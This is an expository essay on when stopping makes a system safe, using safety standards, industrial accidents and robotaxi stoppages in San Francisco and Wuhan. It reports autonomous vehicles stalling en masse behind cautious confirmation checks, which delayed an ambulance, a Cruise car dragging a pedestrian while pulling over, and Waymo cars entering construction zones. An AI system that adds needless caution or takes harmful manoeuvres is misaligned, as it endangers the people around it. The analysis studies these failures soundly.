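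Learning from shocks requires exposure to them, which can hurt people. Jin and Lee want controlled exposure to rare events to become standard practice during deployment. To address this risk, they propose running the tests in simulation or on a small scale, where failures are recoverable, and keeping conventional safeguards in place. If a test is possible only on a live system, they ask for users' consent and a fallback.

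The argument for deliberate shocks depends heavily on this answer. Suppose each shock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hurting someone at first, and each lesson cuts that chance by a tenth. Twenty staged shocks would reduce it to about 1 in 8,000. But if staged shocks are as dangerous as real ones, the chance that at least one of the twenty hurts someone is nearly 1 in 100, and the robot would have learned as much from its first twenty real shocks at the same risk. Staging shocks is worthwhile only if the tests are much safer than the events they imitate, yet similar enough for the robot to learn the same lessons. Jin and Lee accept that conventional robustness may be enough in stable, predictable surroundings.

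A system that learns also comes to differ from the version that was approved. If a fleet of 100 robots runs day and night and changes its own software every month, each version collects about 73,000 hours of operation. If no harm occurs in that time, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the version causes harm less than once in about 24,000 hours. This is far from enough to show that it meets a limit of once per million hours. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if engineers can show that the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour.

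The seminar's nature-inspired group described a structure that might ease this problem. One controller handles the disturbances it was designed for. When something else happens, a second, higher-level controller searches a range of possible controllers for a replacement. Regulators could in principle approve the whole range in advance, so that switching within it would need no new approval. A wider range lets the system learn more but takes more work to approve. The seminar's engineering group noted that, even with advance approval, testers would need evidence that the system had improved in situations nobody had specified.

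## When a system that does nothing is safe, and when it is not

Many safety designs stop the system when it meets a fault that nobody planned for. People lose some service but should not get hurt. The Dagstuhl safety group accepted this approach only for some applications, and the executive summary by Burton and colleagues adds that some autonomous systems must keep operating to stay safe. Neither text explains how to tell the two kinds of application apart.

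### What stopping removes

It helps to split the risk over a given period into three parts. No standard prescribes this split, which is only an aid to reasoning:

$$R = R_{\text{action}} + R_{\text{absence}} + R_{\text{transition}}.$$

Action risk comes from what the system does, as when a delivery robot drives into a visitor. Absence risk comes from what it leaves undone, as when a patient's medicine arrives too late. Transition risk comes from the act of stopping, as when the robot brakes so hard that it spills its load, or so suddenly that a nurse walks into it. Some harms could fit more than one category. For example, a stopped robot that blocks a bed can count as absence risk because a working robot would have moved on. The choice of category matters little as long as each harm is counted only once.

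When utility falls to zero, only the action risk disappears. The total risk can then fall to zero, stay level or rise, as in these three invented cases. Each machine has a faulty sensor, and the figures are chances in a million of harm over the next hour.

| Machine | If it carries on | Absence risk after stopping | Transition risk | Total after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor cleaner in an empty building | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
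| Robot carrying blood for a transfusion | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ventilator, with staff ready to take over by hand | 20 | 500 | 50 | 550 |

Stopping lowers the risk only if the absence and transition risks it adds are smaller than the action risk it removes. Whether stopping is safer therefore depends on the fault as well as the machine. If the ventilator's fault were forcing air into the patient's lungs at a dangerous pressure, keeping it running might be far riskier than 550 per million, and the staff should switch it off.

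### Safe state, fail-safe and fail-operational

In safety engineering, a safe state is the condition a system should retreat to. A 1997 draft of IEC 61508 defines it as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC stands for "equipment under control", the machine or plant that the electronics operate. The definition is about the machine, so switching off the electronics does not necessarily produce a safe state. According to a note in the draft, some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled, and this control may be needed for a short time or indefinitely.

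The draft left out the term "fail-safe" on the grounds that the concept is useful for fairly simple equipment that fails in well-defined ways, but unsuitable for the full range of systems the standard covers. The published second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), still does not explicitly use the concept, but designers may apply it if they meet the other requirements. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition.

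ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that the standard defines neither "fail-safe" nor "fail-operational". They also found that engineers use the terms inconsistently. Some call a car fail-operational if it keeps driving normally after a fault, while others use the term for a car that keeps only a core function going until it reaches a defined state.

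Stolte and colleagues propose definitions based on what the system can still do:

| Term | Keeps a safe state? | Still provides its function? | At nominal performance or better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Does not matter | Does not matter |

Nominal performance is what people expect of the system when it has no fault, so a fail-degraded system may perform above or below the utility floor its users have set. Many engineers use "fail-operational" for the first two rows together, and the term has that broader sense below.

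Under these definitions, a label describes how a system responds to one combination of faults. A system with 20 possible faults has more than a million combinations, and if even one of them is unsafe, the system as a whole is not "fail-safe". Engineers often consider only one fault at a time, which leaves all but 20 of the combinations unexamined.

Whether a component can shut down safely can also depend on another component. Stolte and colleagues describe a car with electronic steering, in which two motors move the same steering rack. If motor A has a fault, it stops exerting force. This is a safe state for the motor only because motor B can still steer. If B alone supplies all the force the application requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B isn't working either, shutting off A leaves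 the car without steering.

### Five premises behind "stopping is safe"

The argument that a system can protect people by stopping needs all of the following premises:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The system can reach it from wherever it is when the disruption happens.
3. Getting there adds little risk.
4. The system can stay there without the function it has lost.
5. Nobody depends on the service in the meantime.

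**A train and the existence of a safe state.** A train halted by its signals on open track meets every premise. In a common signalling design, a small electric current through the rails keeps a relay energised. If a train's wheels short-circuit the rails, a rail breaks or the power fails, the relay drops and the signal turns red. A following train at 160 km/h that slows by 0.5 metres per second every second needs about 2 km and a minute and a half to stop, so engineers space the signals to allow for that distance. Once stopped, the train can stand still for a long time at little risk.

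Stopping can be deadly in other situations. On 11 November 2000, a fire broke out on a funicular train climbing through a tunnel at Kaprun, Austria. The fire damaged hydraulic lines, and the loss of pressure automatically stopped the train inside the tunnel, where smoke trapped the passengers. The fire killed 155 people. The designers had treated stopping on loss of pressure as the safe state, which is sensible when the danger is a runaway train but not when the tunnel is on fire. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Stolte and colleagues cite, calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation.

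**An aircraft and the distance to safety.** An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state by landing and parking, but that may be hours away. Regulators let many twin-engined airliners fly routes up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed, only if the remaining engine and the other essential systems are reliable enough for the diversion.

If both engines stop, the distance an aircraft can glide depends on its height. An airliner that glides 17 km for every kilometre of height it loses can cover about 180 km from a height of 10.5 km. In August 2001, Air Transat Flight 236 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, glided about 120 km in 19 minutes and landed in the Azores. All 306 people on board survived. If the fuel had run out 100 km earlier, the same fault would probably have brought the aircraft down in the sea.

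Cars usually have a much shorter distance to go. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) notes that a car can usually reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stop that ends a trip it cannot complete, in far less time than the trip itself takes. A safety system can therefore protect people by giving up the trip. Reaching that stop still takes some time, however. In Schorn (2021), a fail-operational vehicle must keep specific systems working until a human driver takes over or the vehicle reaches a safe state. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives 10 seconds as an example, which is about a thousandth of 180 minutes. A car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in 10 seconds.

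A car that has stopped may also not be in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition is the state that the car's safety mechanisms bring it to, and that the risk in that state may exceed the accepted threshold, as it might for a car stopped in fast traffic.

Shutting down a chemical plant carries its own risk because it changes temperatures, pressures and flows that were steady, and restarting the plant changes them again. Staff also do many steps by hand that they seldom practise. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, estimates that accidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. The resulting explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180 people.

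Anyone who stops such a plant as a precaution should therefore account for the risk of restarting it. Suppose normal operation causes one accident per million hours and a restart takes 48 hours at five times that rate. The restart then adds $4 \times 48 = 192$ chances in a million of an accident. If a suspect valve adds 2 chances in a million every hour, it would take 96 hours of operation to add as much risk as the restart. This comparison leaves out the risk of the shutdown itself and the ordinary risk that the plant avoids while idle. A valve that added 200 chances in a million every hour would justify stopping within the hour.

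Factory machinery presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Pilz, a German maker of safety controls, explains that today's control systems normally treat the loss of power as the safe state, but that stopping a machine abruptly may create further hazards. The German electrical industry association ZVEI therefore proposes letting a machine run in a degraded condition for a limited time after certain defined faults. ZVEI sees this as a complement to cutting the power and notes that no standard yet describes the approach.

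**A reactor and the effort of staying stopped.** Control rods end the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission go on giving off heat. A common approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives this decay heat as a share of full power:

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left(t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time since shutdown and $T$ the time the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. For a reactor that ran for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, the formula gives:

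| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

The formula is rough, and its estimates are somewhat too low for the first few hours. Even so, the heat after a day can boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three reactors that were running on 11 March 2011 shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, and their useful output was zero from then on. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency power supply. Cooling failed, and all three cores melted over the following days. The plant could safely stop generating electricity, but it had to keep cooling the reactors. A shut-down reactor is therefore in the kind of safe state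 that IEC's note describes, which lasts only under continuous control.

Designers can make a safe state easier to maintain. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses gravity, evaporation and natural circulation to keep its core cool for 72 hours without pumps or outside power. By then decay heat has fallen to about a third of a percent of full power, but that is still around 10 megawatts, so someone has to top up the cooling water.

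An insulin pump supplies small, continuous doses of insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or none. The pump uses only fast-acting insulin, so the user has no long-lasting reserve if it stops. Blood sugar then rises, and within several hours the user may develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can be fatal.

A pump that delivers too much insulin is also dangerous, because very low blood sugar can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. Some pumps therefore stop for up to two hours when a sensor detects blood sugar below a threshold. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues tested this feature in a three-month trial with 247 patients, published in 2013. Their measure of low blood sugar at night, which combined depth and duration, was 37.5% lower in the group with the feature than in the group without it, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. Stopping the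 pump for two hours can therefore be the right response to low blood sugar, even though stopping it for a whole night can be wrong.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that stopping removes an action risk of 10 chances in a million per hour and adds a one-off transition risk of 5, for mistakes in restarting. The absence risk starts at zero and rises by 4 per million per hour with each hour that passes. (All these figures are invented.) A stop of $T$ hours then lowers the total risk if

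$$5 + \int_0^T 4t\,dt \;=\; 5 + 2T^2 \;<\; 10T,$$

which holds when $T$ lies between about 0.6 and 4.4 hours. A shorter stop does not make up for the risk of restarting, and a longer one leaves the patient without insulin for too long. "Go to the safe state" is an incomplete instruction for a device like this, because it needs a time limit and something to do when the limit runs out.

The absence risk also depends on what the patient has at hand. Somebody who notices the alarm and carries an insulin pen can manage without the pump, while a sleeping child cannot. The manufacturer therefore can't determine this risk from the pump's design alone. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) take a similar view of self-driving vehicles in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They recommend that engineers derive resilience requirements from the whole service,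 including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before assigning requirements to individual components.

### Availability as a safety requirement

Availability is usually a matter of quality or cost. The vocabulary in ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines availability as a product's capability to provide a stated function on demand, under given conditions, over its lifetime. A radio that often fails is annoying but hurts nobody. But if losing a function can itself cause an accident, its availability becomes a safety requirement.

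Part 10 of the standard has a clause on such "safety-related availability requirements". The guidance begins with the vehicle's operating states, because a function may be essential in only some of them. For example, losing the steering is dangerous in a moving car but not in a parked one. The clause then covers how to prevent a hazardous event after a fault, how the vehicle may operate once it has reacted to the fault, and how to design hardware and software that tolerate faults. Part 10 is only informative, so the other parts prevail where they differ from it.

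Engineers can test this using two time limits. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to when it could cause a hazardous event. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), the switch from the normal driving system to its backup must fit within this interval. If the vehicle has not reached a safe state by then, it enters emergency operation. The emergency operation tolerant time interval is how long emergency operation can last before the risk becomes unreasonable.

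Suppose a steering motor fails in a bend at 100 km/h and the car would leave its lane after half a second. A backup that detects the fault in 0.1 seconds and takes over in another 0.2 meets that limit. The car then needs 60 seconds to reach a lay-by. If the backup fails once per 100,000 hours, the chance of it failing in those 60 seconds is about 1 in 6 million. If the car instead finished a 10-hour journey on the backup, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Using the backup only to reach the lay-by lets designers choose one that would be too unreliable for normal driving.

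The time limit makes the car less useful, since the passengers end up in a lay-by. A second backup might let them finish the journey, but it would add weight, expense and more parts that can fail. ISO's guidance covers availability only where losing it endangers people, so a car that safely abandoned every second trip could satisfy the guidance and still be useless as a taxi.

### Integrity and continuity in aviation

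The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets requirements for both safety and usefulness in a single standard. Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international civil aviation, covers the satellite navigation signals that guide aircraft to a runway. *Integrity* is the trust a pilot can place in the information, including timely warnings when it should not be used. *Continuity* is the system's ability to work without unplanned interruption during the operation. *Availability* is the share of time the system can offer the service.

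For a Category I approach, in which the pilot must normally see the runway or its lights by a height of about 60 metres, the figures are:

| Requirement | Figure | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | $1 - 2\times10^{-7}$ in any approach | One dangerous error without a timely warning in 5 million approaches |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds | At most 6 seconds between such an error and the warning |
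| Continuity | $1 - 8\times10^{-6}$ in any 15 seconds | One unplanned loss in 125,000 such periods |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 | Between 88 hours and 5 minutes without service a year |

An approach that lasts 150 seconds contains ten 15-second periods, so the chance of losing guidance during it may be as high as 1 in 12,500, which is 400 times the limit for misleading guidance. The limit for misleading guidance is stricter because a pilot who trusts a false signal may fly into the ground, while a pilot who loses the signal can break off the approach and climb away. But climbing away near the ground has its own risks and adds to the crew's workload, so ICAO also limits how often guidance may be lost.

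The requirements roughly match the three parts of the risk, although ICAO does not present them that way. Integrity limits the harm from what the system does, continuity limits loss of service at the worst moment, and availability limits how often pilots must do without the service. A transmitter that is permanently switched off has perfect integrity because it never misleads anyone. It doesn't violate the continuity requirement either, since that covers only operations that began with the service working, but it fails the availability requirement.

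Integrity and continuity also conflict. For example, a monitor might check the signal every 15 seconds and raise an alarm when the reading is too far from its expected value. If normal readings follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3 standard deviations, the monitor gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks, about 340 times the continuity allowance. Raising the threshold to 4.5 standard deviations reduces false alarms to 7 in a million checks, which is within the allowance. However, a fault that shifts the reading by 6 standard deviations would then go undetected 6.7% of the time, compared with 0.13% before.

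With the old sensor, the designers could reduce one kind of failure only by accepting more of the other. A sensor with half the noise eases this conflict. The same fault becomes a shift of 12 standard deviations, which a monitor with the 4.5 threshold would almost never miss.

### Two objections

One could object that the split counts the same thing twice. A ventilator's useful service is keeping a patient alive, so the harm from its absence is the same as the lost utility. On this view, utility should include the risk that a system removes, and a single figure for net benefit would replace both limits.

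The warning about double counting is sound, because an analyst who enters a patient's death both as absence risk and as lost benefit will overstate the ventilator's value. The two scales can stay separate if utility measures service, such as breaths delivered or checks completed, and risk measures harm. Absence risk then depends on how much service the system delivers, and a hospital can use this relationship to refine the floor. The waiting-room robot's floor of 4 checks an hour assumed that nurses could do 6 of the 10 and that the hospital would tolerate no missed checks. If each missed check carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, and the hospital will accept at most 3 in 100,000 per hour from this cause, the robot and nurses may together miss 3 checks an hour, which lowers the robot's floor to 1.

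A single net figure would hide this limit, because a robot that sometimes knocked patients over could score the same as one that missed a few checks. When nobody's safety depends on a service, such as vacuuming an office, there is no absence risk to merge, and the minimum usefulness depends only on what the customer will pay for.

Another objection is that when a robot stops, it only leaves people where they would have been without it, so it does not cause the harm that follows. On this view, stopping should be compared with a world in which nobody had deployed the system. That comparison is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy a system, and it may matter for blame and compensation. An operator deciding whether to stop a running system faces a different choice, because a world in which it was never deployed is no longer an option.

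Deployment also changes what happens when the system stops. Suppose three nurses used to do nine of a ward's ten hourly checks. A robot arrives that does all ten, and the hospital moves two of the nurses elsewhere. When the robot stops, the remaining nurse manages four checks and misses six, five more than before the robot came, so there is absence risk even on the objector's baseline. If the hospital had kept all three nurses on the ward, they would have missed only one check after the robot stopped, and the objection would hold.

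In other cases, the stopped system leaves a danger that exists only because the system was used. The reactor still produces decay heat after it shuts down, and the aircraft has carried people 10 km above the Atlantic. The insulin pump can also create a danger, because its users normally give up the long-acting dose that many people who inject insulin take, which works for about a day. If the pump fails at midnight and the alarm doesn't wake them, they have less protection until morning than they had before they owned it.

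## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped on public roads at about the same time on one evening in San Francisco in December 2025 and on another in Wuhan in March 2026. In San Francisco, one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A driverless taxi on a city street can usually stop within seconds, but these incidents suggest that stopping in traffic is not always a safe state.

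### The minimal risk condition

The engineering term for such a stop is "minimal risk condition", which comes from J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation that the engineering association SAE International maintains. The 2021 edition defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. A Level 4 system, which drives itself within set conditions and doesn't rely on a human to take over, must be able to reach this condition unaided. A note to the definition allows the car to stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or drive itself back to its depot.

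The definition is based on crash risk, so it leaves out the people stuck behind the car. This omission rarely matters much when a single car fails, because other drivers see the hazard lights and go around it, a remote assistant is free to help, and a recovery crew can arrive within an hour. But if a few hundred cars stop together, they may block the routes around one another and need the same assistants and crews at once.

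### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark over a large area. Alphabet's Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

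Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests eventually came in faster than staff could answer them.

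Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one from Waymo (2026) and one from the city, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give most of the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
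| 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 17:14 | The city sends out an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking fire crews on Grant Avenue |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |

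The busiest period came after the suspension. Waymo let passengers finish their trips and directed the other cars to park, then return to their depots in waves. Some of those cars presumably had to cross the same dark junctions on the way.

Waits become long when requests even modestly exceed what the assistants can handle. Suppose ten assistants take an average of one minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If eight requests a minute arrive at random, the average wait is about 12 seconds. If twelve a minute arrive, the queue grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next car to join the queue will wait 12 minutes. The 50% rise in requests has made the wait about 60 times as long. Waymo has not published the number of requests it received. In a later post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide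 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Some experts told Axios they suspected instead that a loss of mobile phone coverage had cut the cars off from the assistants. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention coverage. A car waiting at a junction for an answer hasn't necessarily reached what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, since it may only be pausing before it continues, though it would look the same to the drivers behind it.

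#### How many cars stopped

The county's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, about 500 more than the company had in the city. That figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 p.m. among the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point, an average of 1.9 per car. The Voice of San Francisco also concluded that some cars stopped more than once. Nobody has published how many different cars stopped, but it was at most 829.

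California's regulators count a stoppage event when a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. The 1,593 stops therefore total at least 53 hours. Waymo cautions that some were unrelated to dark signals, because a car stuck in a traffic jam can also be counted. It says that in over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Some of these cars were already out of traffic.

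#### What the stops did to the city

San Francisco's records show 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One employee's call lasted 53 minutes. In the Grant Avenue incident, dispatchers were still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

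The city acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the robotaxis' effect from that of the blackout, which also left human drivers in gridlock. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most of those calls were unrelated to robotaxis, but busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city's records list at least four. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours, but the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems began "almost immediately".

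At the same hearing, a Waymo representative said the company's cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. That figure counts only crashes, so it would not include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. The city's filing doesn't record whether the delay harmed anyone.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, ran its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads. The next day, the traffic police said in a notice that cars had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, that nobody was hurt, and that the preliminary explanation was a system failure (TechNode, 2026; Caixin Global, 2026). The notice gave no total, but a traffic officer said in a video that the failure affected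 at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026).

Passengers had very different experiences. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one who waited ten minutes for staff who were due in five, according to the screen, and then pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and suggested getting out, and the door opened normally. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls. Leaving the car was also risky on an elevated road with passing traffic. Some people were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (2026).

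The evidence for rear-end collisions is weaker. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of robotaxis that other cars had hit from behind. A commentary published in July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), states as fact that several such collisions occurred. The police notice does not contradict this, since a collision can damage cars without hurting anyone.

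The same commentary attributes the stops to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which it says triggered a "minimal risk strategy" in every affected car, but it cites no official source. A lost connection would fit both the simultaneous stops and the agent's remark about a network fault, but so would other shared causes, such as a faulty software update. On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. On 5 September, 金融科技日报 reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The police's preliminary explanation, a "system failure", appears to be the only official one so far.

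After its cars stood in the road for one evening, Apollo Go suspended its service in the city for four months. By 3 August customers could order rides again in three districts, mostly in suburban areas. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that a 10 km ride had cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi. Some residents wanted the service back because it was cheaper, while one driver said traffic flowed better without it.

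Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which also kept Baidu's competitors from expanding. According to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026), China began authorising robotaxis again in July.

### Why simultaneous stops cost more

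Robotaxis that stall at the same time block streets for longer in total than the same number stalling on different days, partly because they have to wait for the same recovery crews. Suppose a city has one crew, which needs 30 minutes to clear a stalled car. If ten cars stall on ten different days, each blocks its street for 30 minutes, or 300 minutes in all. If all ten stall at once on different streets, the first blocks its street for 30 minutes, the second for 60, and so on up to 300 for the last. The total is then 1,650 minutes, five and a half times as much.

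The delay to other drivers grows faster still. A blockage that lasts twice as long catches about twice as many drivers and holds each of them about twice as long on average, so the total delay grows roughly with the square of the duration. Counting a 30-minute blockage as one unit of delay, the ten separate days cost 10 units, while the simultaneous stops cost

$$1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2 + \ldots + 10^2 = 385.$$

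This assumes that nobody can pass a stalled car. In an article that Lightsource reposted, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that drivers go around a single stalled Waymo, but that a few stalled together look dangerous and prompt people to call the city.

Emergency vehicles face a similar problem. Suppose an ambulance has three possible routes, and on an ordinary day each has a 1% chance of being blocked, independently of the others. All three are then blocked on one trip in a million. If stalled cars become 30 times as common during a blackout, each route has a 30% chance of being blocked, and the chance that all three are blocked rises to $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, which is 27,000 times the ordinary chance.

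Averages hide this difference. Imagine two fleets of 1,000 cars. In one, each car stalls independently on one day in 1,000. In the other, all the cars stall together on one day in 1,000. Both fleets average one stall a day, and a test of any single car would give the same result. But the first fleet has ten or more stalls on the same day only about once in 10 million days. If the cost of a day with $N$ stalls is proportional to $N^2$, its average is

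$$E[N^2] = (E[N])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(N),$$

which comes to about 2 for the first fleet and 1,000 for the second.

A fleet fails in this way only when its cars share a cause, which could be software, maps, a cloud platform, a mobile network or a pool of remote assistants. Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that the San Francisco stalls looked like an "operational management failure", because too many cars needed help at once. More assistants would have shortened the queue, but a staff large enough for a citywide blackout would have little to do on most other days. Giving the cars enough information to manage without help avoids that expense. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces requests for help, and that a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert.

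Stopping a whole fleet at once can still be the right response. If an update caused every car to ignore red lights, the company should stop them all, even if that blocked many roads. Sending the cars to the kerb in groups, as Waymo did late in the day, would do much less damage than halting each one wherever it happened to be.

### Pulling over, and driving on

Moving out of traffic is not always safer than stopping in it, though it would have spared drivers in both cities much of the trouble. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

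Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a side impact with another car, but here the manoeuvre, which was meant to reduce risk, caused the harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

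On California freeways, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem from the one in the blackout, as they kept going when they should have held back. In May 2026, the company paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars later entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

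Waymo points out that neither incident caused a collision or an injury. The DMV's concern was that cars kept entering construction zones, where people work on foot, despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it may resume freeway service. In the meantime it can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and it still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

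Nothing published so far connects these incursions with Waymo's promise after the blackout that its cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". The two cases do show why no single level of caution suits every situation. Suppose, using invented figures, that crossing a dark junction without confirmation carries a 1 in a million chance of serious harm. If an assistant answers in ten seconds, asking does almost no harm and the car should ask. If the answer takes ten minutes, one such wait in 1,000 blocks an emergency vehicle, and one of those blockages in 100 leads to serious harm, then waiting carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times that of crossing. Driving into a construction zone may be far riskier than crossing a dark junction, so a long wait there could still be the better choice.

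Stopping would not have solved the problem on Interstate 280 either, because a car that halts in a freeway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The sensible response was to slow down and stay behind the patrol vehicles, which requires a car to recognise what the officers are doing. That is harder than detecting an obstacle.

### How rules treat stopping

Early rules were mainly about bringing a single car to a stop. UN Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021 to cars that can drive themselves on motorways while a human stays ready to take over. If the human doesn't respond to a request, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally inside its lane and at no more than about 4 metres per second every second. A car that stops in a live lane can therefore be complying with the regulation. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit,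 takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h, from which stopping takes 9 seconds and 163 metres.

California also requires companies to include stoppage events in their quarterly reports to the Public Utilities Commission. The 120-second threshold determines which stops they must report, but does not require a car to move on within that time. Waymo objects that the count is unreliable because only an expert review of each stop can show whether the car needed help. San Francisco complains that the companies treat the details as confidential, so the city cannot see where its streets were blocked or for how long.

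A state law, AB 1777, whose emergency provisions took effect in July 2026, lets emergency officials send robotaxi companies an electronic message marking an area to avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. At the March hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, contrasted "the 30 seconds that the law requires" for a response with the roughly 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone. CBT News reports that the DMV is also developing rules on remote fleet operations.

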